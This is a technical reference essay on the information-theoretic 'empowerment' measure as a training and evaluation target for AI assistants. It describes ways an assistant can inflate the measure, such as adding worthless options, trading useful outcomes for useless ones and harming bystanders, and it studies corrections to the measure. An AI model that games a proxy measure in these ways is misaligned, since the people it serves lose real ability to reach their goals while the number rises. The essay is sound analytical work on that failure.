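# Ways an assistant can inflate measured human empowerment without serving the person

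## How human empowerment is measured and when a rise counts as inflation

Human empowerment is a measure of how much a person's actions can change what happens next. The idea began in research on artificial agents, as a way to give a robot or a simulated animal a goal when it has no task. Researchers have since applied it to AI assistants, either by training an assistant to raise the empowerment of the person it works with or by judging a finished assistant by whether that person's empowerment went up. The measure is attractive because nobody has to tell the assistant what the person wants, but it can rise while the person is no better able to get what they want.

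In this setting, a person and an assistant act on the same environment. The person has a goal and moves toward it, perhaps clumsily. The assistant can observe the environment and the person's movements but not the goal. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), short for "assistance via empowerment", gives the example of a robot that operates four doors. The person wants what lies behind door C. A robot that tries to guess the goal may choose B and help with the wrong door. A robot that works from the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening the other two would not increase the person's empowerment, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

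The usual alternative is goal inference, in which the assistant guesses what the person wants. It keeps a list of candidate goals, watches what the person does and shifts probability toward the goals that would explain it. This requires a human model, which is a set of assumptions about how the person perceives, chooses and errs. If the person makes mistakes the model does not allow for, or if the true goal is not on the list, the assistant can become confident in the wrong goal and help with that.

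### Counting options in bits

The measure uses two ideas from information theory. One is mutual information, the amount, in bits, that an observer can learn about one variable from another. Suppose a person picks one of two actions with equal probability and an observer sees only the outcome. If the outcome shows which action the person took, the observer learns one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the outcome is the same for both actions, the observer learns nothing. Mutual information depends on how the world responds to each action and how often the person takes it.

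Channel capacity removes the second dependence. The channel is in effect a table with one row for each action, giving the probability of each result. Its capacity is the largest mutual information between actions and results that any mix of actions could produce. The capacity describes the person's situation and stays the same however the person behaves.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what the agent later perceives:

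$$E = \max_{p(a^n)} \sum_{a^n,\,s} p(s \mid a^n)\,p(a^n)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a^n)}{\sum_{b^n} p(s \mid b^n)\,p(b^n)}$$

Here $a^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, $s$ is the agent's sensor reading after those $n$ steps, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on these sequences. The $b^n$ in the denominator ranges over the same sequences. The fraction is the probability of a reading after one particular sequence, divided by its average probability across all sequences. If these probabilities are always equal, the logarithm is zero and so is empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result, so it has no control over the world. An agent that can reliably force the world into either of two states it can tell apart has 1 bit of empowerment. Work on assistance applies the formula to the person's actions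 and usually replaces the agent's perception with the later state of the environment.

The following example of the formula was calculated by hand for this reference, as were the later ones marked "by hand". A person is again in a corridor with four doors, but each door now leads to a different room, and the person has time to go through exactly one. Each of the four actions leads with certainty to a different room. If the person chooses each door with equal probability, an observer who sees which room they end up in gains log2 4 = 2 bits of information about their choice, and no other mix of actions gives more. If two of the doors are locked, and anyone who tries a locked door takes the open one beside it instead, the person still has four actions but can reach only two rooms, so empowerment falls to log2 2 = 1 bit. In general, empowerment is log2 k bits when the person can reliably reach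 k outcomes that the measure can distinguish. Each doubling of k adds one bit, so going from two rooms to four counts for as much as going from 32 to 64.

Capacity can fall sharply when actions become less reliable. Suppose all four doors are open, but on half of the trips a faulty guidance system sends the person to a random room. The person reaches the intended room with probability 0.625 and each of the others with probability 0.125. A hand calculation gives a capacity of about 0.45 bits, less than a quarter of the original 2, although the person can still reach every room.

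Whoever measures empowerment also has to decide which later states of the world count as distinct outcomes. An option is an outcome that the person could bring about by some action or sequence of actions. If standing in the corridor counts as an outcome, and a locked door leaves the person standing there, the same building yields log2 5 = 2.32 bits with every door open and log2 3 = 1.58 bits with two of them locked (calculated by hand).

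The designer must also choose a horizon, which is the number of steps ahead at which outcomes are counted. On an open grid, where an agent can step in four directions or stand still, Klyubin and colleagues give the empowerment at n steps as log2(2n² + 2n + 1). The agent can reach 5 cells in one step (2.32 bits), 13 in two (3.70 bits) and 61 in five (5.93 bits). In a ten-by-ten maze, they found values between 1 and 2.32 bits at one step and between 4.50 and 6.41 bits at ten. A figure in bits therefore means little without its horizon, and the choice of horizon can determine whether empowerment appears to rise or fall. An assistant that props open a nearby cupboard and locks the way out of the building would raise the person's empowerment at a short horizon and lower it at a long one.

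### Effective empowerment

Capacity is hard to compute, since it involves a search over everything the person might do, and the mix of actions that achieves the maximum may be one that no actual person would follow. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train their assistant on a different quantity, effective empowerment: the mutual information between the actions the person actually tends to take and later outcomes, given how the assistant actually behaves. At a single moment it is

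$$I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)$$

where $a^H_t$ is the person's current action, $s_t$ the present state and $s^+$ a state some random number of steps into the future. That number follows a geometric distribution with parameter 1 − γ, so near futures weigh more than distant ones and γ does the work of the horizon. With γ = 0.9 the measure looks about ten steps ahead on average. The assistant's full objective is a discounted sum of this quantity over the interaction, which favours moves that give the person influence later as well as now.

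With all four doors open, capacity is 2 bits for everybody in the corridor. A person who takes the first door on 90% of trips, and divides the rest evenly among the other three, has an effective empowerment of 0.63 bits (calculated by hand). A person who always takes the first door has an effective empowerment of zero, because an observer who knows this habit learns nothing from seeing where they end up. If that person became disoriented and began picking doors at random, their effective empowerment would rise to 2 bits with no change to the building. So a low value doesn't necessarily mean the person lacks control, and a rise can come from a change in their habits. Effective empowerment cannot exceed capacity as long as both use the same actions, outcomes and horizon, because capacity is the maximum over all patterns of behaviour, and the person's real pattern is one of them.

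In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) trace the distinction between capacity and effective empowerment to a 2011 thesis by Philippe Capdepuy and explain it with a mountain. Capacity, which they call potential empowerment, is high for a hiker at the peak, where many trails begin. Effective empowerment is high for hikers who go down by different trails. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), from the same month, treats capacity as a rating of a state and effective empowerment as a rating of a set of policies, or rules for acting, from that state. Papers on assistance often use "empowerment" for either, so a reader of a reported rise has to find out which one rose. Below, "empowerment" on its own means capacity.

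### The case for the measure

Klyubin and colleagues summarize the advice behind empowerment as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Their examples are money, status in a group of chimpanzees and mobility in the board game Othello, which are all worth having before one knows how one will use them. An assistant that does not know a person's goal is in a similar position, because it has to help without knowing what the person will use their options for.

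Du and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld, a simulated grid of cells containing a person and some blocks too heavy for the person to move. The person heads greedily for a goal cell. The assistant can slide a block into any adjacent free cell, and it can see the person and the blocks but not the goal. In one layout, the person is at the centre of the grid with a block on each of the four sides. Counting only the person's own position, they have one reachable cell, so their empowerment is log2 1 = 0 bits. Removing one block gives them two possible cells after one step, or 1 bit, and removing all four gives them five, or 2.32 bits (calculated by hand). An assistant that maximises empowerment will therefore free the person without inferring their goal.

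Du and colleagues estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final states, where a state included the positions of the person and the blocks. They ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as failed if the person had not reached the goal within 1,000 steps. The mean step counts below include only successful trials.

| Kind of assistance | Person at centre: success | Mean steps | Person in corner: success | Mean steps |
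|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 | 100% | 5.24 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal among them | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.1 |

With the person at the centre, the empowerment method succeeded every time, while goal inference with a large set of candidate goals failed in half of the trials. In the failures, an assistant that was mistaken or unsure about the goal slid a block on top of it. The person then walked up to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and they stayed stuck until time ran out. A person who could point, or an assistant that tried something else after a long silence, might have escaped, so the 50% failure rate is weak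 evidence about goal inference in general. It is better evidence that an assistant without a list of goals cannot get stuck in this way. When the list was short and correct, goal inference also succeeded every time, in little more than half the steps that empowerment took. Du and colleagues accept that empowerment is not the best method when an assistant can infer the goal accurately.

The result did not hold when Myers and colleagues made the task harder by raising the number of blocks from two to five, seven and ten. On these grids, the method of Du and colleagues did worse than an assistant that moved at random, while an assistant that Myers and colleagues trained on effective empowerment did much better. The newer assistant also beat the random one in three kitchens of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In the Cramped Room kitchen, it scored 91.3, the random assistant 69.3 and the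 older method 5.1. Because the newer assistant uses both a different measure and a different way of estimating it, the comparison doesn't show which change helped. All of these tests used simulated people.

Real people have taken part in two studies. In the first, Du and colleagues had 20 participants land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a copilot that could override their controls. On average, participants landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one whose reward included a bonus for the variance of the craft's possible end positions. This variance is an easily computed stand-in for empowerment.

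*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025), the other study, is the strongest recent argument for the approach because it concerns a product that many people use. The researchers built a coding assistant that continues a program only while the next text is predictable to a language model, and then stops. They reasoned that predictable text carries little of the programmer's influence over the finished program, so a programmer who has to type it has low effective empowerment at that moment. If the assistant types it instead, the programmer sooner reaches a point where their choice matters. Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained one with a 20-token limit on its suggestions, without knowing which was which. Seventy-eight percent said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2%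 of the other's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted. The empowerment assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, against 333 for the other.

The empowerment assistant's suggestions were also about half as long, averaging 44 characters against 82, so brevity may explain some of the preference for it. Brevity probably doesn't explain all of it. In a simulation where a language model played the programmer, Ellis and colleagues also tested an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens. For two of the three assistant models, its acceptance rate came close to the empowerment assistant's, but the simulated programmer finished fewer programs correctly with it. All the problems came from competitive programming, so the result may not apply to ordinary software work.

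Both studies judged the assistant by what the participants achieved or preferred, so they are evidence for empowerment as a training target in a way that a rise in measured empowerment alone would not be. Theorems by Myers and colleagues and by Ji and colleagues also support this target, showing that empowerment is a lower bound on expected reward under certain assumptions about what people want.

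### When a rise is inflation

Inflation is a rise in measured empowerment with no gain in the person's ability to get what they want, or what they would want if they changed their mind or their circumstances changed. An unused option can still be valuable, as a fire exit is when there is no fire. Showing that a rise is inflation therefore requires showing that the new options would be useless for any goal the person might plausibly come to have, not just that the person ignores them.

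Such a gap can arise because the formula for empowerment does not include goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) objects to empowerment on this ground and proposes instead a measure of goal-attainment power that sums the modelled person's likelihood of attaining each possible goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves how the two kinds of quantity relate. A person might hold any one of several mutually exclusive goals. If they can attain whichever one they hold, an observer can infer that goal from what happens, so events must carry a good deal of information about it. That information can reach the world only through the person's actions, and empowerment limits how much those actions can convey. A person who can attain many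 goals must therefore have substantial empowerment, but substantial empowerment does not guarantee that a person can attain many goals.

Their worked case has four goals, three time steps and a choice between two assistants. One assistant lets the person flip any of seven switches that have no bearing on the goals, and blocks every route to the goals themselves. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes eight choices. Three steps give 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable courses of events, or 9 bits. The other assistant freezes the switches and opens the routes. The person can now reach any of four goals at any of three steps, or stay put throughout, which makes 13 courses of events and 3.70 bits. Replace the second assistant with the first, and measured empowerment rises by 5.3 bits while the number of attainable goals falls from four to zero. (The count here covers whole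 courses of events. A count of final states alone would give smaller numbers.)

This result is derived in a model and involves no trained assistant. It shows that inflation is possible and has no upper limit, since adding switches and steps widens the gap indefinitely, but it doesn't show how often an assistant would inflate empowerment in practice. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal, so that no option was worthless by construction. They ranked states by empowerment and by a score that rises with goal attainment, and the two rankings agreed moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.58 (1 is perfect agreement). Even in these favorable conditions, higher empowerment is some evidence that a person is more capable, but not proof.

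Many reported rises will combine real gain with inflation. If an assistant increases the number of rooms a person can reach from two useful ones to eight, but only one of the six new rooms is useful, measured empowerment rises by 2 bits. The number of useful rooms rises from two to three, a gain of 0.58 bits (calculated by hand). The remaining 1.4 bits or so are inflation.

A rise in empowerment that comes with a drawback is not inflation if the person can now do something they could not do before, though people may dispute whether the trade-off is worthwhile. In the gridworld, the person at the centre took 4.8 steps on average with the empowerment assistant and 2.57 with a well-informed goal-inferring one, but the empowerment assistant's help works whatever the goal turns out to be. Participants in the spacecraft study said that the empowerment copilot steadied the craft but took away some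 of their sideways control, and they landed about twice as often with it.

Harm to third parties is a separate problem from inflation, because the user's gain may be real even when someone else is harmed. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander to small gridworlds and trained assistants to serve only the user. Across four kinds of assistant, the bystander had less effective empowerment than under a randomly acting assistant in 27% to 56% of the random layouts when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and in 49% to 96% when it inferred the user's goal. One assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stayed on the goal cell for the rest of the episode. Goal inference did more harm overall, so the problem is not specific to the empowerment measure. In a preliminary test, rewarding the assistant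 for the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in about half of the layouts where the user-only assistant had lowered it, but significantly reduced the user's reward. A more accurate measure of the user's empowerment would not resolve this conflict between the two people's interests.

Inflation proper can happen in several ways. The assistant can add options that count as distinct outcomes but serve nothing the person wants. It can add options that the person cannot perceive, does not know about, or cannot use because they make errors when choosing or have too many options to consider. It can keep the person in states that leave many outcomes possible, instead of letting them reach the state they were heading for. It can refuse or delay a commitment, which is a choice by which the person deliberately gives up some of their own later options. Finally, the estimator,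 the procedure that computes the empowerment number from samples or a learned model, can return a higher figure even though the person's control has not changed.

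## Options that add to the count but not to what the person wants

An assistant can raise a person's measured empowerment by making new states reachable that the person has no use for, because a useless state counts as much as a useful one. Adding a second route to a state the person can already reach doesn't raise it, because empowerment depends on which states the person can reach, not on how many routes lead there.

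In the four-door example from Du and colleagues, door D duplicates door C because both lead to the same place. With B and C open, the person can reach two places and has log2 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. If the robot also opens D, the person has three usable doors but can still reach only two places, so empowerment stays at 1 bit (calculated by hand).

Suppose D leads to a separate empty room. Opening it raises the number of outcomes from two to three and empowerment from 1 bit to 1.58, so a robot that maximises empowerment will open it. If the robot can hold only two doors open at a time, it has no reason to prefer B and C over B and D, since either pair gives 1 bit (calculated by hand). It may therefore open D and leave C shut, even if the person wants what is behind C.

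Whether something is a duplicate depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the state records which doors are open, going through D leaves the world in a different state from going through C, so the second route counts as a new outcome. In Du and colleagues' gridworld, two runs that left the person in the same cell counted as two outcomes if a block had ended up somewhere else. Software has many differences like this, such as the same report under two file names or the same window in two corners of the screen. But a designer who removes them all may lose something useful, because a second door to the same room is worth having if the first one sometimes jams.

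### A rise of four bits with no gain

In a hypothetical building, a person can reach four rooms, never wants to be anywhere else, and never makes a mistake. The assistant unlocks 60 empty, numbered closets, and the measure counts each one as a separate outcome. The number of outcomes rises from 4 to 64, and empowerment rises from 2 bits to 6 (calculated by hand). The person got where they wanted on every trip before the change and still does. If nobody would ever have a use for an empty closet, all four added bits are inflation.

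The closets do no harm to a person who always chooses correctly, but they can distract the assistant from things that would help. Unlocking a fifth useful room would add 0.32 bits, while unlocking two closets adds 0.58. Measured empowerment can rise even when the assistant takes away something the person wants. Suppose the assistant can unlock the closets only by locking one of the four rooms. The person can then reach 63 outcomes, so their empowerment is 5.98 bits. If they want each of the four rooms equally often, their success rate falls from 100% to 75% (calculated by hand).

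The building has the same structure as the example with the seven useless switches, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derived in a model. The assistance experiments described so far did not test for this failure, so they don't show how often a trained assistant would seek out useless options such as closets.

Unwanted options inflate effective empowerment less, because it depends on what the person does. If the person visits the four rooms equally often and never opens a closet, their effective empowerment is 2 bits before and after the change. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents this as an advantage, because an assistant trained on the measure should help people reach the states they desire, not simply all states. But where people go is only a rough guide to where they want to go. If the person idly looks into a random closet on one trip in ten, their effective empowerment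 rises to 2.86 bits (calculated by hand), while a fire exit they want but never use adds nothing.

### What the theorem about reward assumes

At first sight, the closets look like a counterexample to the theorem by Myers and colleagues that makes effective empowerment a lower bound on expected reward. The theorem, number 3.1 in their paper, holds for a sufficiently long horizon:

$$\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_H, \pi_R)^{1/2} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}^{\gamma}_{\pi_R}(\pi_H)$$

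$\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the person and the assistant, and $\mathcal{E}_\gamma$ is the discounted sum of effective empowerment over their interaction. $\mathcal{J}$ is the person's expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over everything they might want. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at high values they almost always choose the action with the highest expected reward. The constant e is about 2.718.

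The inequality implies that the average reward is at least (e/β) times the square root of effective empowerment. Doubling effective empowerment therefore raises this minimum by about 41%. The actual reward can still fall while empowerment rises, as long as it stays above the minimum.

The proof starts from very long horizons, at which the direct effect of any single action fades away. An observer can then learn about the distant future from an action only by learning about the person's goal, which continues to shape what the person does. Actions therefore cannot carry more information about the future than they carry about the goal. The rest of the proof limits how much information they carry about the goal. The modelled person acts differently under different goals only to the extent that their actions affect the reward they expect, so actions that reveal a lot about the goal must also earn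 a good deal of reward.

The theorem assumes that some pair of policies gives every state a positive probability of occurring. It also makes an assumption that matters more here, which Myers and colleagues call skill coverage. Under skill coverage, the person's reward function distributes a fixed total of reward over all the states, and every possible distribution is equally likely. The person is then as likely to want a closet as a kitchen. Myers and colleagues note that the argument can work for other distributions, but then needs a correction term to favour the states people are more likely to want.

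A single trip through the building is simpler than the theorem's setting, but the averaging works the same way. Suppose the person is equally likely to want any one of the 64 places. With only the four rooms open, they succeed with probability 4/64, or 6.25%. With everything open, they always succeed. This is a sixteenfold increase, and log2 16 is 4 bits, which equals the rise in empowerment. A person with these goals who always chose correctly would also visit all 64 places equally often, so their effective empowerment would reach the full 6 bits (calculated by hand). If people wanted each closet as often as each room, the four bits would be a real gain.

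The person in the example wants only four of the 64 goals in the average, the four rooms, and their success rate for those was 100% from the start. The theorem's assumption is false for this person, so the theorem does not apply and the example does not contradict it.

What skill coverage assumes depends on how finely the designer divides the world into states. Suppose the designer splits each closet into ten states, according to how far its door stands open. The building now has 604 states, and the four rooms' share of the expected reward falls from 6.25% to 0.66% (calculated by hand), even though nothing about the person has changed.

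### The dispute over counting options

Economists and philosophers were arguing about the same problem long before anyone applied empowerment to assistants. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer the person choosing. They proposed three axioms:

- **Anonymity:** any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom.
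- **Monotonicity:** two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, does not change how the sets compare.

Anonymity, independence and monotonicity each sound reasonable, but the only ranking that satisfies all three is counting the options. In the building, a person who can enter only the kitchen has, by anonymity, as much freedom as one who can enter only a closet. If the library is then unlocked for both, they are still equal by independence. Repeating such steps shows that any two sets of the same size rank equally, and monotonicity then places larger sets above smaller ones. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle".

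Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, relaxed the axioms to see which of them was responsible. If an extra option need not increase freedom, as long as it does not reduce it, the only possible rankings are counting and one that treats all sets as equal. If adding a shared option may also turn a difference between two sets into a tie, rankings that count options up to some maximum and ignore the rest become possible too. A maximum of four would stop the closets from adding anything, but four closets would still rank equal to the four rooms. Foster concludes that anonymity is the key axiom, and as long as it is kept, no ranking can tell good options from bad ones.

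Empowerment has anonymity built in because its formula uses only the probabilities of outcomes, not what the outcomes are. Replacing a kitchen with an equally reachable closet therefore doesn't change the result. When a person can reliably reach any of k outcomes, empowerment is log2 k, so it ranks sets of options in the same order as counting them does.

The economist Amartya Sen rejected measuring freedom by counting options. Costella (2023) recounts his view in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*: the extent of a person's freedom depends on the value of the options they have. Counting gives a choice among three good jobs the same score as a choice among three dreadful ones.

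One could instead value a set of options by the best one in it, as economists traditionally do. The closets then add no value, but locking three of the four rooms doesn't reduce it either, as long as the person prefers the fourth. Foster gives the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. By this standard, she is no worse off if engineering is the only occupation open to her than if she picks it from a wide range of attractive careers.

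David Kreps suggested in 1979 why the other careers might matter: people are uncertain about their own future tastes, so they have reason to value flexibility. Kenneth Arrow later proposed a ranking that, as Foster describes it, assigns a probability to each set of tastes the person might turn out to have and averages the value of the best available option under each. In symbols, the value of a set A is

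$$V(A) = \sum_i p_i \max_{x \in A} u_i(x)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of tastes $i$ and $u_i(x)$ is the value of option $x$ to a person with those tastes. Suppose that reaching the one place the person wants is worth 1 and every other place is worth 0. V is then the person's expected success rate. It is 4/64 for the four rooms if the person is equally likely to want any of the 64 places, and 1 if they want only the rooms (by hand).

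Foster points out that Arrow's rule can reduce to counting when all possible preferences are equally likely. Skill coverage plays the same role as that assumption in the theorem about reward. Someone who values flexibility and claims to know nothing about future tastes will therefore end up counting options, but any knowledge of those tastes is a reason to stop counting.

### Whose preferences, and which differences

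A ranking based on preferences has to specify which ones it uses, and a person's current preferences are a poor choice. Costella describes Bob, who prefers being a doctor to being a farmer until a new government bans medical education, then adapts and comes to prefer farming. Judged by Bob's current preferences, the sets of options he had before and after the ban each contain one best option. If the ranking counts only best options, there appears to be no loss of freedom.

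Several economists, including Robert Sugden and, in later work, Pattanaik and Xu, proposed using the preferences that a person could reasonably hold. Bob could reasonably want to be a doctor, so the ban counts as a loss. If nobody could reasonably want an empty closet, the 60 closets count for nothing. Costella reports that attempts to define "reasonable" by an objective standard, or by the preferences common in a person's society, have not won agreement. The philosopher Constanze Binder would instead derive reasonable preferences from the person's own deeper values. That avoids imposing an outside standard, but it requires knowing how the options rank under each of those values, and people may not know this about themselves.

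Another approach is to measure how much the options differ. A choice between a red car and a blue car seems to offer less than a choice between a car and a train, though each has two options. In *On diversity and freedom of choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (2000) studied a rule based on similarity. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe developed a theory of diversity in which a set's value depends on its members' attributes, with each attribute counted once no matter how many members share it. If each of the four rooms has its own attribute worth one point, and all the closets share a single attribute worth one point, then unlocking the closets raises the total from 4 to 5, whereas plain counting would raise it from 4 to 64. This result depends on someone's decision to give no points for the number on each closet door.

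### Unwanted options that still matter

An option that a person does not want can still be useful to them. They may want it later, as in Kreps's argument. Costella argues that it can matter even if they never change their mind, because people express their values by choosing, and they can do this only if they have an alternative. Bob's decision to become a doctor shows what he cares about partly because he turned down farming. If he wants his career to express his values, having an option that he rejects helps him get what he wants.

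Costella thinks a rejected option has this value only if it meets three conditions. The person must be able to compare it with the best option in the set, they must not be indifferent between the two, and it must not be worse in every respect they care about. Farming meets the last condition if, say, Bob likes working outdoors. Costella's example of an option that fails is being beaten to death, since nothing Bob cares about counts in its favour.

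Costella describes a harder case, in which Chris cares about animals, sustainability and good food, and all three favour noodles with tofu over steak. Chris might still want steak on the menu in order to turn it down. Costella replies that the steak is valuable to Chris only because other people would order it, and that it probably would not be valuable to Chris in a society without meat lovers. If that is right, an option's value can depend on other people's attitudes, which a measure of one person's reachable states leaves out.

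The 60 closets still add nothing under Costella's conditions, unless the person sees some point in an empty closet, such as a quiet place to make a phone call. But the argument makes it harder to justify calling a rise inflation. An evaluator has to ask whether anything the person cares about would give them a reason to want the new options. Answering that is easier than ranking everything the person wants, though it still requires some knowledge of their wants.

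### Merging similar outcomes

The simplest correction is to treat similar states as one outcome. If the designer counts all the empty closets as one outcome, unlocking them raises the number of outcomes from four to five and empowerment from 2 bits to 2.32. This reduces the inflation from 4 bits to 0.32.

Merging removes repeated outcomes but does not identify which outcomes are worthless. It would not help with 60 rooms that each contained a different piece of broken furniture. It also does not stop the assistant from replacing useful outcomes with useless ones. If the assistant unlocks the closets and locks one of the four rooms, merging still leaves four outcomes, which are the three open rooms and "a closet". Empowerment stays at 2 bits, while the person's success rate falls to 75% (calculated by hand).

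The designer also has to decide which differences matter, and a wrong decision can hide a real gain. Two entrances may look interchangeable to everyone except a person who cannot climb the steps at one of them. If the 60 new rooms were clinics that looked alike but treated different illnesses, merging them by appearance would reduce the measured gain to 0.32 bits, even though the benefit would be large. An automatic procedure that groups states by how similar they look to a camera would make this mistake, because grouping them by use requires knowing what people use them for.

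### Weighting outcomes by a prior over goals

The goal-attainment power of Heitzig and Potham refers to goals explicitly, so one might expect it to leave out the closets. For each possible goal $g$, it takes the modelled person's capability $C_g$, which is roughly the probability that they attain the goal, with a discount for delay. It then combines the capabilities as

$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

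where ζ is a number greater than 1, so that one reliable goal counts for more than two unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. A person who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log2 k bits. If each of the 64 places is a possible goal, unlocking the closets raises goal-attainment power from 2 bits to 6, just as it does empowerment. If only the four rooms are possible goals, the figure stays at 2 (by hand).

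Heitzig and Potham's axioms make it hard to leave the closets out. One requires every state to belong to at least one possible goal. Another, which they call neutrality, makes all goals count equally, much as anonymity does for options. The designer could satisfy both by making "be in an empty closet" a single goal, which would have the same result as merging.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort their measure, for instance when some goals have many more variations than others. In an appendix, they consider treating each state as a separate goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. This removes one opportunity for error or manipulation, but in the building example it also guarantees that the measure rises by the full four bits.

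In their conclusion, Heitzig and Potham suggest exploring a more promising idea, though they report no test of it. The assistant could start out ignorant of the person's goals, assign a prior probability to each possible goal, and revise these probabilities with experience. The measure would then use an expected value under these probabilities instead of the plain sum. By changing how fast the assistant learns and unlearns, a designer could move between an assistant that only empowers the person and one that only pursues the goals it has inferred.

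The following hand-calculated figures show the effect such weighting would have in the building, assuming that the person wants exactly one place at a time and reaches it if it is open.

| Probability that the person wants one of the closets | Expected success before unlocking | Expected success after unlocking | Rise in the weighted measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93.75% (all 64 places equally likely) | 6.25% | 100% | 4.00 bits |
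| 50% | 50% | 100% | 1.00 bits |
| 10% | 90% | 100% | 0.15 bits |
| 1% | 99% | 100% | 0.01 bits |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |

When all goals are equally likely, the weighted measure rises by as much as plain empowerment. The rise shrinks toward zero as the closets become less likely goals. In every row, the gain in expected success equals the probability that the person wants something new. If the prior is accurate, weighting corrects for worthless outcomes and for useful outcomes lost in exchange.

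Weighting options by what people want requires somebody to say what they want, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. Heitzig and Potham expect that an assistant could derive possible goals from general statistical data of the kind language models already encode, without data about the individual. A prior from such data would serve people with common goals best. Suppose one person in a thousand needs a step-free entrance and everyone else can already get where they want to go. Opening that entrance raises the weighted measure by only about 0.001 bits (by hand calculation), although it raises that person's success rate from zero to 100%.

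Learning the prior from the individual's own behaviour has a different weakness. Someone who has never been able to enter a room has probably stopped trying, so the assistant will see little evidence that they want to go in and little reason to unlock it. This is Bob's problem again, with the added danger that the evidence may never appear if the assistant leaves the room locked. Learning the prior this way also brings back the errors of goal inference, like those in Du and colleagues' gridworld when the true goal was missing from the list.

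A designer can guard against such neglect by giving every outcome some minimum probability, but the minimums add up. At 0.1% each, 60 closets have a combined probability of 6%, and 600 have 60%. As the number of worthless outcomes grows, the prior gets closer to equal weights again, and the measure gets closer to a simple count. To avoid this, the minimum would have to apply to groups of similar outcomes, and the designer would still have to choose the groups.

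These difficulties are more serious for training than for evaluation. An evaluator checking whether a reported rise of four bits is real may need only a rough prior, because any prior that gives the closets little weight will remove nearly all of the rise. An assistant in training has an incentive to produce whatever outcomes the prior overrates, so small errors in the prior can have large effects. Methods that combine empowerment with goal inference face the same risk to the extent that they rely on the inferred goals. Unweighted empowerment also assumes a prior, because it treats all states as equally likely to be what the person wants. In the building, this means assuming a nearly 94% chance that the person wants an empty closet.

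## Options the person cannot perceive or does not know about

A person could at least see the 60 closets. Measured empowerment can also rise because of outcomes the person would never notice or commands they have never heard of.

### Whose perception defines an outcome

The original definition of empowerment counts outcomes by the agent's own sensor readings, so it excludes outcomes the agent cannot perceive. Klyubin and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that can push a box around an open grid. If the sensor reports only the agent's position, empowerment over five steps is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without the box. If the sensor also reports the box's position, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 distinguishable combinations of the two positions, even though the agent's possible moves and the world are the same. When the box is too heavy to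 push, sensing its position does not change empowerment, because the agent cannot move it.

Work on assistance usually counts states of the environment, which the assistant can record in much finer detail than a person can perceive. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the person and the assistant share a state space and have no separate observations, which Myers and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. Their simulations therefore could not show what an assistant does when it sees more than the person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also assume that everything is observable, though they point out that human goals are coarse compared with a full description of the world. For example, someone who wants a clean room doesn't care where each particle of dust lies.

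Measuring through the person's perception can lower the figure or leave it the same, but it can never raise it. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let A be the person's actions, S the full state afterward and O what the person perceives of it. If the actions affect O only by way of S, then

$$I(A;O) \le I(A;S)$$

To prove this, write the information that S and O together carry about A in two ways:

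$$I(A;S) + I(A;O \mid S) \;=\; I(A;O) + I(A;S \mid O)$$

The second term on the left is zero, because someone who knows the full state learns nothing more about the actions from a partial view of it. The second term on the right cannot be negative, so I(A;O) cannot exceed I(A;S). This holds for every mix of actions, including the one that maximizes I(A;O), so the capacity measured in the full state is at least as large as the capacity measured through the person's perception.

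The proof fits Klyubin and colleagues' setting, in which the agent fixes a sequence of actions in advance and the measure covers only the final outcome. It needs more care when a measure covers a whole course of events and the person reacts along the way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues faced this problem when they traced how a person's goal affects the world through actions. The ordinary inequality does not apply in that case because actions depend on earlier events as well as on the goal. They replaced it with a version based on directed information, which counts only the influence of actions on later events.

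### Twenty settings and two pictures

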